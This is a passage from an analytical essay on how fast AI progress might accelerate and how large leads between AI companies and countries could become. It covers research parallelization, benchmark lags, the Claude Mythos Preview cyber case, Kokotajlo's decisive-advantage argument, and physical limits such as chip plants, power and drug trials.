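More chips can also shorten a training run, so a company with more of them may wait less than its rivals. Suppose that training is the only delay, that each new model is twice as good as the one before, and that the leader has enough chips to finish a run in 45 days while its follower needs 90. In a year, the leader could complete about eight rounds, for a 256-fold improvement, and the follower about four, for a 16-fold improvement. But no company can do all of a training run at once, however many chips it has, because some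 steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

### How many researchers can work at once?

The same difficulty applies to research as a whole. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

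An AI company also couldn't avoid these steps by testing every possible model at once. If a model had 10 trillion internal settings, each either on or off, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

In the standard growth model, some effort can be wasted, but doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work together at any moment. Raising that limit requires better ways to divide up the work, share results and avoid repeating one another.

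What happens after automation depends on how quickly those methods improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard model's conclusions still hold. If they improve more slowly than that number grows but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

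AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with all of the original's knowledge, without years of education, and they can share code and results. They also won't leave to found a competitor. But copies of the same model tend to approach problems in the same way, so a hundred of them may all miss the same idea. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time gain in coordination, and still to produce a great deal of technological progress. He also points out that AIs could become more intelligent, which would help even if adding more of them did not.

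Evidence on the value of adding more AI labour is limited. Cunningham and colleagues describe a July 2026 test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns from paying people to do the same work, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, fell much more slowly. The AI result comes from a single run, and it doesn't show whether the agents were getting in one another's way or had just run out of easy ideas. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when adding more stops helping.

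A limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work together would affect the leader first. If the limit were 100,000, a leader with a million AI researchers would do research no faster than a follower with 100,000, as long as the researchers were equally clever and both sides had the same compute for experiments. The leader could still use its spare chips to run more experiments. It could also lengthen its lead if it found a better way to coordinate its researchers and kept it secret.

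### Where AI can check its own work

AI developers have relied heavily on internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is more capable than they are.

Mathematics and coding offer a way round this. An AI can attempt a problem many times, and a computer can check each proof or run each program within moments. The AI then learns from the attempts that succeeded. In biology, it might have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and the results would cost more and be less clear.

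In much of AI research, as in coding, an agent can quickly test its work. It can change a training program, run it and see whether it has become faster. But a new network design may show its value only in a large model, and nobody has a quick test for whether an AI has become wiser. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress may accelerate first in "narrow" abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, while broader ones lag.

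A burst of narrow progress might soon end, because the parts of training that AI can't improve would come to use most of the compute. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Training is then almost twice as efficient, but further work on the same process can save at most another 0.5 units.

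Researchers disagree about how serious a shortage of data would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call progress in algorithms is progress in data. Others argue that better algorithms mostly let AI learn more from the data it has, in which case data need not hold it back. Some improvements to data, such as removing bad text, may work only once. But AI could help create new practice problems, and there may be much more to gain from those.

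A company with more computing power can generate and check more attempts at mathematics and coding problems, so the leader's advantage in those fields will grow if it has the most chips. Extra chips help much less where data have to come from the outside world. The leader will advance more slowly there, but a follower may need just as long to gather the same data, so the lead could last a long time without becoming very large.

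### The work that AI still can't do

The usual condition for an explosion, r above 1, assumes that AI can do every part of research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks what would happen if people always had to do some of it, but a steadily shrinking share. For an explosion to happen then, AI would have to become more efficient, so that the same chips could do more work, and learn to do more kinds of task, both fast enough. If it only became more efficient, the tasks that people still had to do would hold up the research. If it only learned new tasks, the company would have to spread the same chips over more and more work.

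Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, if AI did half of all research tasks at no cost, people could focus on the other half and research effort could rise to as much as 6 times its current level. If AI did 90% of tasks, the maximum would be about 370 times. These maximums depend heavily on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If it can't at all, they fall to 2 and 10 times.

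Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is learning new tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work it previously couldn't do. At that rate, after three doublings people would do about 6% of the work they do now. This assumes that AI can do any task that takes people less than a certain time, but some short tasks depend on judgement that AI may lack.

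In this model, the compute needed to run AI is more likely to prevent an explosion. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These figures put the returns to research effort at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52), just enough for acceleration. Across many runs of the model with different assumptions, 49% produced an explosion, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even under the assumptions that produced one.

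Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that for today's partly automated research to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research output by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so output would have had to rise about ninefold between the two. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high and still amounts to only 9% a point. But this is an average over the whole period, and each point probably adds more now than it did at the start.

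Partial automation of research might still produce explosive growth when progress in one field helps the others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields. In the simulation, better technology raises output, which pays for more research, and growth becomes explosive within six years. They found that bottlenecks would not prevent explosive growth if AI took over tasks fast enough. But as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

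If some tasks stay hard to automate, the leader will be the first to have to wait for its human experts, while followers narrow the gap by automating the easier work. Extra chips would not help the leader much with those tasks. A follower with better experts could then move ahead, or the leader could hire those experts away.

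## How large are today's leads, and how quickly do rivals catch up?

In December 2026, the leading AI companies are at most a few months apart, and the order changes often. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models on sale by about three months on one measure and by six months or more on others. These figures all exclude models that companies have built but not released.

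### Turning test scores into months

The usual way to convert a lead in benchmark scores into time is to find when the leader first offered a model that scored as well as the follower's, then count the days from that date to the release of the follower's model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Kimi scored 337, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 nobody had published a stronger open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

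Such figures measure how long ago Anthropic was at Moonshot's current level. A lead is the time Moonshot will need to reach Anthropic's present score of 368, and the two are equal only if Moonshot improves as fast as Anthropic did. If it improves half as fast, it will need twice as long.

Epoch AI used a more elaborate version of the method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not better by a statistically significant margin, a test it used because the scores have margins of error. The average lag between the two dates was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so there is no sign that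 open-weight developers are catching up.

### A close race at the top

The companies that keep their weights private are closer together. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was about two points behind Astra. Three weeks earlier, Google's best model on the index had been eight points behind the leader.

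Other tests rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first across a set of fields that includes chip design, biology and finance, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, set a record in mathematics while Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in programming, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If programming matters more than mathematics for speeding up AI research, a company that is second overall could still be ahead in the more important skill.

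In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was three points behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, an eight-point gap corresponded to a lag of four to six months, so three points would be roughly two months. On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above October's best score. Leads at the top change with each release, so a measurement from a single day can mislead.

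### The United States and China

China's strongest models have mostly been open-weight, so the lag of open-weight models also roughly measures how far China is behind the United States. In Epoch AI's data from the spring, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026, slightly more than a closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025. China was therefore at least five months behind in April, and by Raschka's measure is about three months behind now. The two figures come from different indexes, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed.

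China has stayed this close with far fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. So a follower can apparently build a nearly equal model with much less compute. But the lag compares only each country's best model, not how many copies each could run. A country with seven times the compute could run far more copies as AI researchers working on the next model.

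### Why the lag depends on the test

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks.

The same difference appeared in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12. Some of the increase may be because the new tests are harder or cover different skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro got 67% on a test of command-line work, more than any other model, but only 37% on an exam of expert-level questions, compared with 68% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

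In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with its own tests in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models. On short, single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which take dozens of steps, it did only as well as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks and couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked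 hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. But if followers really are further behind on long tasks, that matters here because AI research consists mostly of long tasks.

Followers are not necessarily twice as far behind in cybersecurity as in general. The three-month figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't yet public when Barry measured a lag of six to seven months. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), AISI found that Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out five months after that model.

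### What the companies haven't released

All these figures measure the lag from the date the leader released or announced a model. Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and a follower matches it three months after the release, the measured lag is three months but the actual lag is five.

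Epoch AI expects its estimate of the gap to be too low on balance, because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Companies that publish their weights have less reason to do this, though followers may also have unreleased models, which would make the true gap smaller. In a fast takeoff, estimates based on released models would understate the lead even more, since the leader might be several generations ahead of anything it sold.

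### How followers catch up

Followers can learn a great deal from what others publish. Research papers describe new methods, and open-weight models let anyone examine a finished system. A leader can stop publishing while losing almost no revenue, though it may find it harder to recruit scientists who want credit for their work. But it can't stop others from publishing, and selling a product reveals that such a product is possible, which helps followers direct their research.

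*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The leader can make this harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning. To prevent it completely, the leader would have to stop selling access and give up the revenue.

A leader that kept its best model to itself instead of selling it would also get no feedback on it from users. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could pull clearly ahead by training their models directly on such feedback.

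The leader's staff know its methods, and some will take jobs elsewhere. Higher pay can persuade people to stay, and a company can let each person see only part of the work, but researchers who can't talk to one another work more slowly. This source of leaks may shrink if AI takes over research, because fewer people would need to know the latest methods.

A follower gains the most at once by stealing a model's weights. The weights are a file, and whoever copies it has the finished model without paying for the research or training. The thief still needs chips to run the model and doesn't automatically learn how to make the next version. Protecting the weights costs money and slows down the people who need to use them, but the company can still sell access to the model.

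Secrecy cannot stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. Several companies train similar networks on similar data, and they often try the same ideas at about the same time. Secrecy also cannot stop rivals from buying compute, although a leader may buy up chips before they can, and a government can restrict exports.

A leader could keep most of its secrets, but lose some revenue, by selling a weaker version of its best model or waiting a few months before selling the best one. How long it could afford to wait depends on who funds it. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that Google's parent company had funded the AI developer DeepMind for years despite losses of about a billion dollars a year. If AI made the whole economy grow quickly, though, competitors who sold their best models could reinvest the money and soon outspend a company that relied on its savings.

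### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic chose not to sell a model that it thought was far ahead of its rivals' in one dangerous skill. On March 29, before Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning American officials about the model, and quoted an unpublished company draft calling it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

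Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In AISI's tests, the model carried out attacks on poorly defended networks that would take human professionals days. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to the model so they could secure their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the recipients as a few major technology companies.

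Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and compared Mythos Preview's score with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. This lead applies mainly to exploiting flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding them, because Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, which led to much more searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

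A model that is seven months ahead of a trend can have a much smaller lead over its closest rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and sold it to the public. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, from the news site The Decoder, reports AISI's comparison, in which GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hardest short tasks and Mythos Preview solved 69%, a difference within the margin of error. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3.

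The two models were less evenly matched than they looked. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received. When AISI tested the stronger version, it completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no other model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GPT-5.5 scored 162. OpenAI had certainly passed Mythos Preview by October, when GPT-6 Astra scored 171. So OpenAI was between two weeks and six months behind, depending on the test.

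People also disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a leap for the whole field. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who concluded that the model broke the trend only for Anthropic. On general benchmarks, Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models and was now narrowly ahead. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis meant anything.

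On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, along with the less restricted Mythos 5. Later that month, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models were catching up too quickly for restrictions to matter. This was premature, since in October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index still scored below Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in AISI's new simulations, arrived seven months after Mythos Preview, which gave defenders that long to prepare for attackers who could use such a model without safeguards.

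Secrecy worked much less well against OpenAI. Few people outside Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview, so OpenAI could hardly have distilled it, and sixteen days is too short to train a large model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have been working on GPT-5.5. AISI attributed the skill at hacking to general improvements in reasoning, programming and working without supervision. Any company that makes those improvements will get the same skill, whether or not it knows what its rivals have.

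The case is weaker evidence of how much a company loses in sales by keeping a model secret. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of sales, but according to The Decoder, some critics thought it lacked the computing power to serve more customers anyway. Anthropic also announced the model and held it back to fix other people's software. A leader that wanted to use such a model against its rivals would have had no reason to announce it.

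### Could one project win a gradual takeoff?

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even if AI progress were gradual, like a much faster Industrial Revolution, there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage. He was challenging the common view that this would require a sudden takeoff, since rivals would always be close behind in a gradual one.

He based this on how quickly weapons used to become obsolete. The best fleets of 1850 were out of date by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships, and fighter planes could easily have shot down those built 30 years earlier. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. Nobody conquered the world this way because no country ever got 30 years ahead of the other great powers. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs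 smuggled out the plans.

Kokotajlo argued that an AI company might do better because it has far fewer people than a national economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. It also would not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. If every project can use all public ideas as well as its own secret ones, the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if everyone else together discovers far more.

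Kokotajlo imagined a leader whose one-year lead shrinks to six months as some of its secrets leak. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal 5 to 50 years of progress at that earlier pace, though he wrote 15 to 150. For six months to equal the 30 years his argument requires, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

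The historical comparisons are also weaker than they look. A 1939 army sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and parts that the industry of the time could not supply. Germany was also already one of the strongest countries in the world, whereas an AI company starts with a tiny share of the world's wealth and no army.

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

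He compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own work, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Public progress is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly, and at their new speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds.

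The table below uses made-up numbers to apply this to a six-month lead when progress becomes ten times as fast. In the last row, both projects speed up on the same day. Each month, both get 90 new ideas from public research, and the leader adds 10 of its own while the follower adds 8. The figures in that row are for one year after the speed-up.

| Situation | Lead | Capability gap, in progress at the old pace |
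|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Each project relies on its own work and nothing leaks | 6 months | 5 years |
| The follower learns each of the leader's discoveries after one month | 1 month | 10 months |
| The follower learns each discovery after 18 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| Most progress is public, and the leader's secrets don't leak | 26 days | 8 months |

If research speeds up tenfold, secrets must also leak ten times as fast to keep the capability gap from growing. Secrets that used to leak after six months would have to leak after 18 days. If they leak after one month, the lead is much shorter in time than before but larger in capability. But where most progress is public, the lead shrinks to under a month even if the leader never loses a secret. An eight-month gap is far smaller than the 30 years in Kokotajlo's argument.

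Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He guessed that doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to gain one. He also still expected leaks to speed up less than research, though he was no longer sure that this would protect a lead. When he defended the original post, he had given the example of human spies, who have to work their way up inside an organisation. AI might speed up other kinds of leak much more, such as hacking or working out a rival's methods from its products.

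Today's AI companies seem to fall between the second row and the last. They keep many of their methods secret, but Moonshot's three-month lag suggests that followers learn something from what others publish and sell. If AI comes to do most research inside a few companies, and those companies publish less of it, they will move towards the second row.

### Lags in earlier races

Bostrom used Cold War technology races to estimate how far apart competing AI projects might be. Here are the dates for five of the technologies he considered.

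| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
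| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up, as it does with AI benchmarks. The hydrogen bomb has two dates because the Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from ordinary fission, and the Soviet Union didn't test a true two-stage bomb until 1955. The American spaceflight of May 1961 lasted 15 minutes and didn't reach orbit, and the United States first put a person in orbit nine months later.

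Bostrom argued that the length of a takeoff matters relative to such lags. If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before the next project began. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it lasted months or a few years, either outcome would be possible. Lifland's median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence is about two years. At that pace, a follower four years behind, as the Soviet Union was with the atomic bomb, would not yet have started when the leader finished. A follower three months behind, as Moonshot appears to be, would start when the leader was an eighth of the way through.

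The cases with short lags probably resemble AI more closely. In spaceflight, both countries had been building rockets for years before one of them reached space, much as OpenAI was already working on GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with spies inside the project, in part because it had to mine uranium and build reactors and factories. A rival that stole an AI model could run it immediately on chips it already owned. If it had too few chips, the theft would help it much less, and acquiring more could also take years.

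## Which physical limits would slow a leader outside the laboratory?

Suppose a company has AI far better than anyone else's and expects its nearest rival to catch up in six months. Its AI can design a better chip, drug or robot in an afternoon, but what the company could have six months later depends mostly on which machines already exist. It could change software almost at once and convert some factories to new uses within months, but building a new chip plant takes years, and so does finding out whether a drug works.

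### From a design to a working chip

The leader would probably want chips most, because they run its AI and its experiments. It would send a chip design to a plant, most likely one of TSMC's in Taiwan, a company that makes the most advanced chips for nearly every AI developer. Machines there build up each chip layer by layer, which takes months even when nothing goes wrong. The chip then has to be joined to fast memory, which other companies make and which can run short even when chips don't.

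If the existing plants are full, making more chips requires more plants. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, telling investors in April 2026 that it "takes two to three years to build a new fab", or chip plant, and another one to two years to raise its output. The leader would have to cut these three to five years to six months to have a new plant at full output before its rival caught up.

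A chip plant can take months to start production after its building is finished. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company had finished building its second Arizona plant and was installing the machines. TSMC did not expect production there until the third quarter of 2027, about nine months later, which was still earlier than it had first planned. It also expects to wait until 2030 to use the newest machines for printing patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML already sells them, but Wei, TSMC's chief executive, wants the technology to mature first.

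Better AI could shorten some of these waits by improving construction planning or finding faults in new machines sooner. But chip makers also have a commercial reason not to hurry. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* quotes Wei saying he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real, because TSMC was about to invest more than $50 billion in a year. A leader that expected a fast takeoff would have to persuade its suppliers to invest on that expectation too, or pay them in advance.

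The quickest way to get more chips is to use existing plants better. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC is converting machines from an older generation of chips to a newer one, though supply is still likely to be tight for three years. AI could also design chips that do more work and can be made with existing equipment. However, TSMC also sells to the leader's rivals, so higher output would help them too unless the leader bought it all.

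If a follower starts building an identical plant six months after the leader, both will wait years for their plants, and the leader will then have one more factory than the follower for only six months.

### Power, buildings and voters

A company that already has chips can install them quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis. xAI says this took 122 days. It used portable gas turbines until it could get enough power from the grid. So a leader could build a large data centre within six months if it could find the chips, a suitable building and a temporary source of power.

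Doing this many times over would be harder. Large sites need new power lines, transformers and often their own power stations, and by 2025 the few companies that make big gas turbines were booked years ahead. AI might design a better turbine, but someone would still have to cast and test the blades.

Local people can also refuse to have a data centre nearby. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres on nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

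Votes that block data centres can limit AI in the same way as geology, by causing a shortage of sites and power. Better engineering, such as data centres that use less water, might win over some voters but could not overturn a vote. These votes would do little to stop a company with a six-month lead, because it would rely mainly on data centres it already had and could build new ones elsewhere. They would matter more if the race lasted years, and they would slow American developers but not Chinese ones.

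Over six months, the main energy limit on AI is how fast people can build power stations and connect them. Total energy supply is a more distant limit. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that solar power on Earth could eventually supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses.

### Waiting for nature to answer

Some delays come before anyone can build anything, because nobody yet knows what will work, and experiments on chemicals, cells or patients take time.

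In September 2026, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing before a company asks for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Paperwork will take up some of that time, but the disease usually worsens over months and years, so doctors need a long time to see whether a drug has slowed it. A company whose AI was six months ahead might choose a better drug, but it would have to watch its patients for just as long.

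Testing a prediction in physics can take even longer. Theorists predicted a particle called the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists detected it in 2012, after building a machine powerful enough to produce it.

In November 2026 a researcher at the drug company Pfizer turned this argument into a model. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats research as choosing which idea to test next. With some probability *s*, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise the researcher picks one at random. If a fraction *u* of the ideas would work, then:

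chance that the next test succeeds = s + (1 − s) × u

Luuk sets *s* at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If half of all ideas would work, the two researchers' chances of success are 55% and 95%, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred would work, the chances are about 11% and 90%, and it is 8.3 times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

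Intelligence saves the most tests when nearly all ideas are bad. Software tests are quick anyway, but a test in the physical world can take weeks or years, and even a superintelligence has to run the tests that succeed. Suppose a project needs ten successes in sequence, each test takes a month, and one idea in twenty would work. An ordinary researcher who tested one idea at a time would need nearly six years, and the superintelligence about 11 months. Even a researcher who never chose a bad idea would need ten months. If each test took a day, the superintelligence would finish in about 11 days.

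Luuk also ran simulations in which testing one idea could make it possible to test others. The table gives the average time to make every available discovery, in units of the time a software test takes. A physical test takes 100 units.

| Problem | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, most facts already known, no useless ideas added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
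| The same, with three useless ideas for every potentially useful one | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Software, few facts known, nine useless ideas for every potentially useful one | 90 | 11 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with delays for permission at ten important steps | 146 | 52 | 2.8 times |
| Physical experiments, few facts known, nine useless ideas for every potentially useful one | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
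| The same, with delays for permission at ten important steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk's numbers come mostly from the assumptions. Physical research takes nearly 100 times as long because Luuk made each test take 100 times as long. The limit of 9 depends on setting ordinary intelligence at 0.1. For a weaker researcher, set at 0.009, the limit is 100, and the superintelligence was 55 times as fast as that researcher in the simulated physical experiments. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale.

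The model also fixes how long a test takes, which Luuk calls its strongest assumption. A cleverer scientist might invent an instrument that gave the answer in a day instead of a month. Luuk replies that someone would have to build and check it first, but concedes that later tests could then be much faster, which the simulation leaves out. Each simulated test also settles only one idea, whereas scientists can learn something about hundreds of ideas from one good experiment. Luuk expects this to reduce the number of experiments by no more than a constant factor, but a factor of ten would cut a five-year project to six months.

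Luuk calls anything that takes minutes to a couple of weeks "fast" and anything that takes months or years "slow". The paper is therefore an argument against AI transforming the physical world within a couple of weeks, but much weaker evidence against a leader doing so over several months.

### Could better science avoid the wait?

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues the opposite, that advanced AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Its argument starts from the growth in research effort, which is about 4% a year for humans. On trends at the time of writing, the research effort that AI could contribute was growing about 25-fold a year, because the number of AIs that the same chips could run was growing tenfold and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold.

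Forethought estimates that a century of progress in ten years would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. It raises this to 10,000 times as a cautious allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative forecast, the largest training runs have stopped growing, but AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

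This margin is not enough on its own, because a thousand times more thinking does not help if experiments are a true bottleneck. Forethought also needs to show that AI could get round the bottleneck, and it suggests several ways.

Scientists could replace some experiments with simulations, particularly in chemistry, materials science and robotics, and could learn more from data they already have. Forethought gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Finding these shapes in the laboratory would have taken millions of years of researchers' work. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had found by experiment over several decades. In a field without such data, scientists would have to do the experiments first.

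AI could also get more out of each experiment. If laboratory time were the scarcest resource, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into choosing what to test and studying the results. People who had lost their desk jobs, and eventually robots, could run more experiments under AI's direction.

Running many tests at once would greatly shorten the ten-step project described above. If the ordinary researcher could test 20 ideas each month, at least one would succeed in about 96% of months, and the project would take under 11 months instead of nearly six years. That is slightly faster than the superintelligence would be if it tested one idea at a time. So a follower with enough laboratories might keep up with a much cleverer rival, as long as the tests didn't all fail for the same reason. Neither could finish in less than ten months, because each step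 depends on the one before.

Forethought's last argument is that technology does not have to advance in every field. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, large enough advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could produce a century of progress on average. This is reasonable as a claim about total progress, but a leader that wanted a particular machine would need progress in every field the machine depended on.

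If a century of technological progress were spread evenly over a decade, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary rate. That lead would be valuable, but well short of the 30 years in Kokotajlo's argument.

### Factories that build factories

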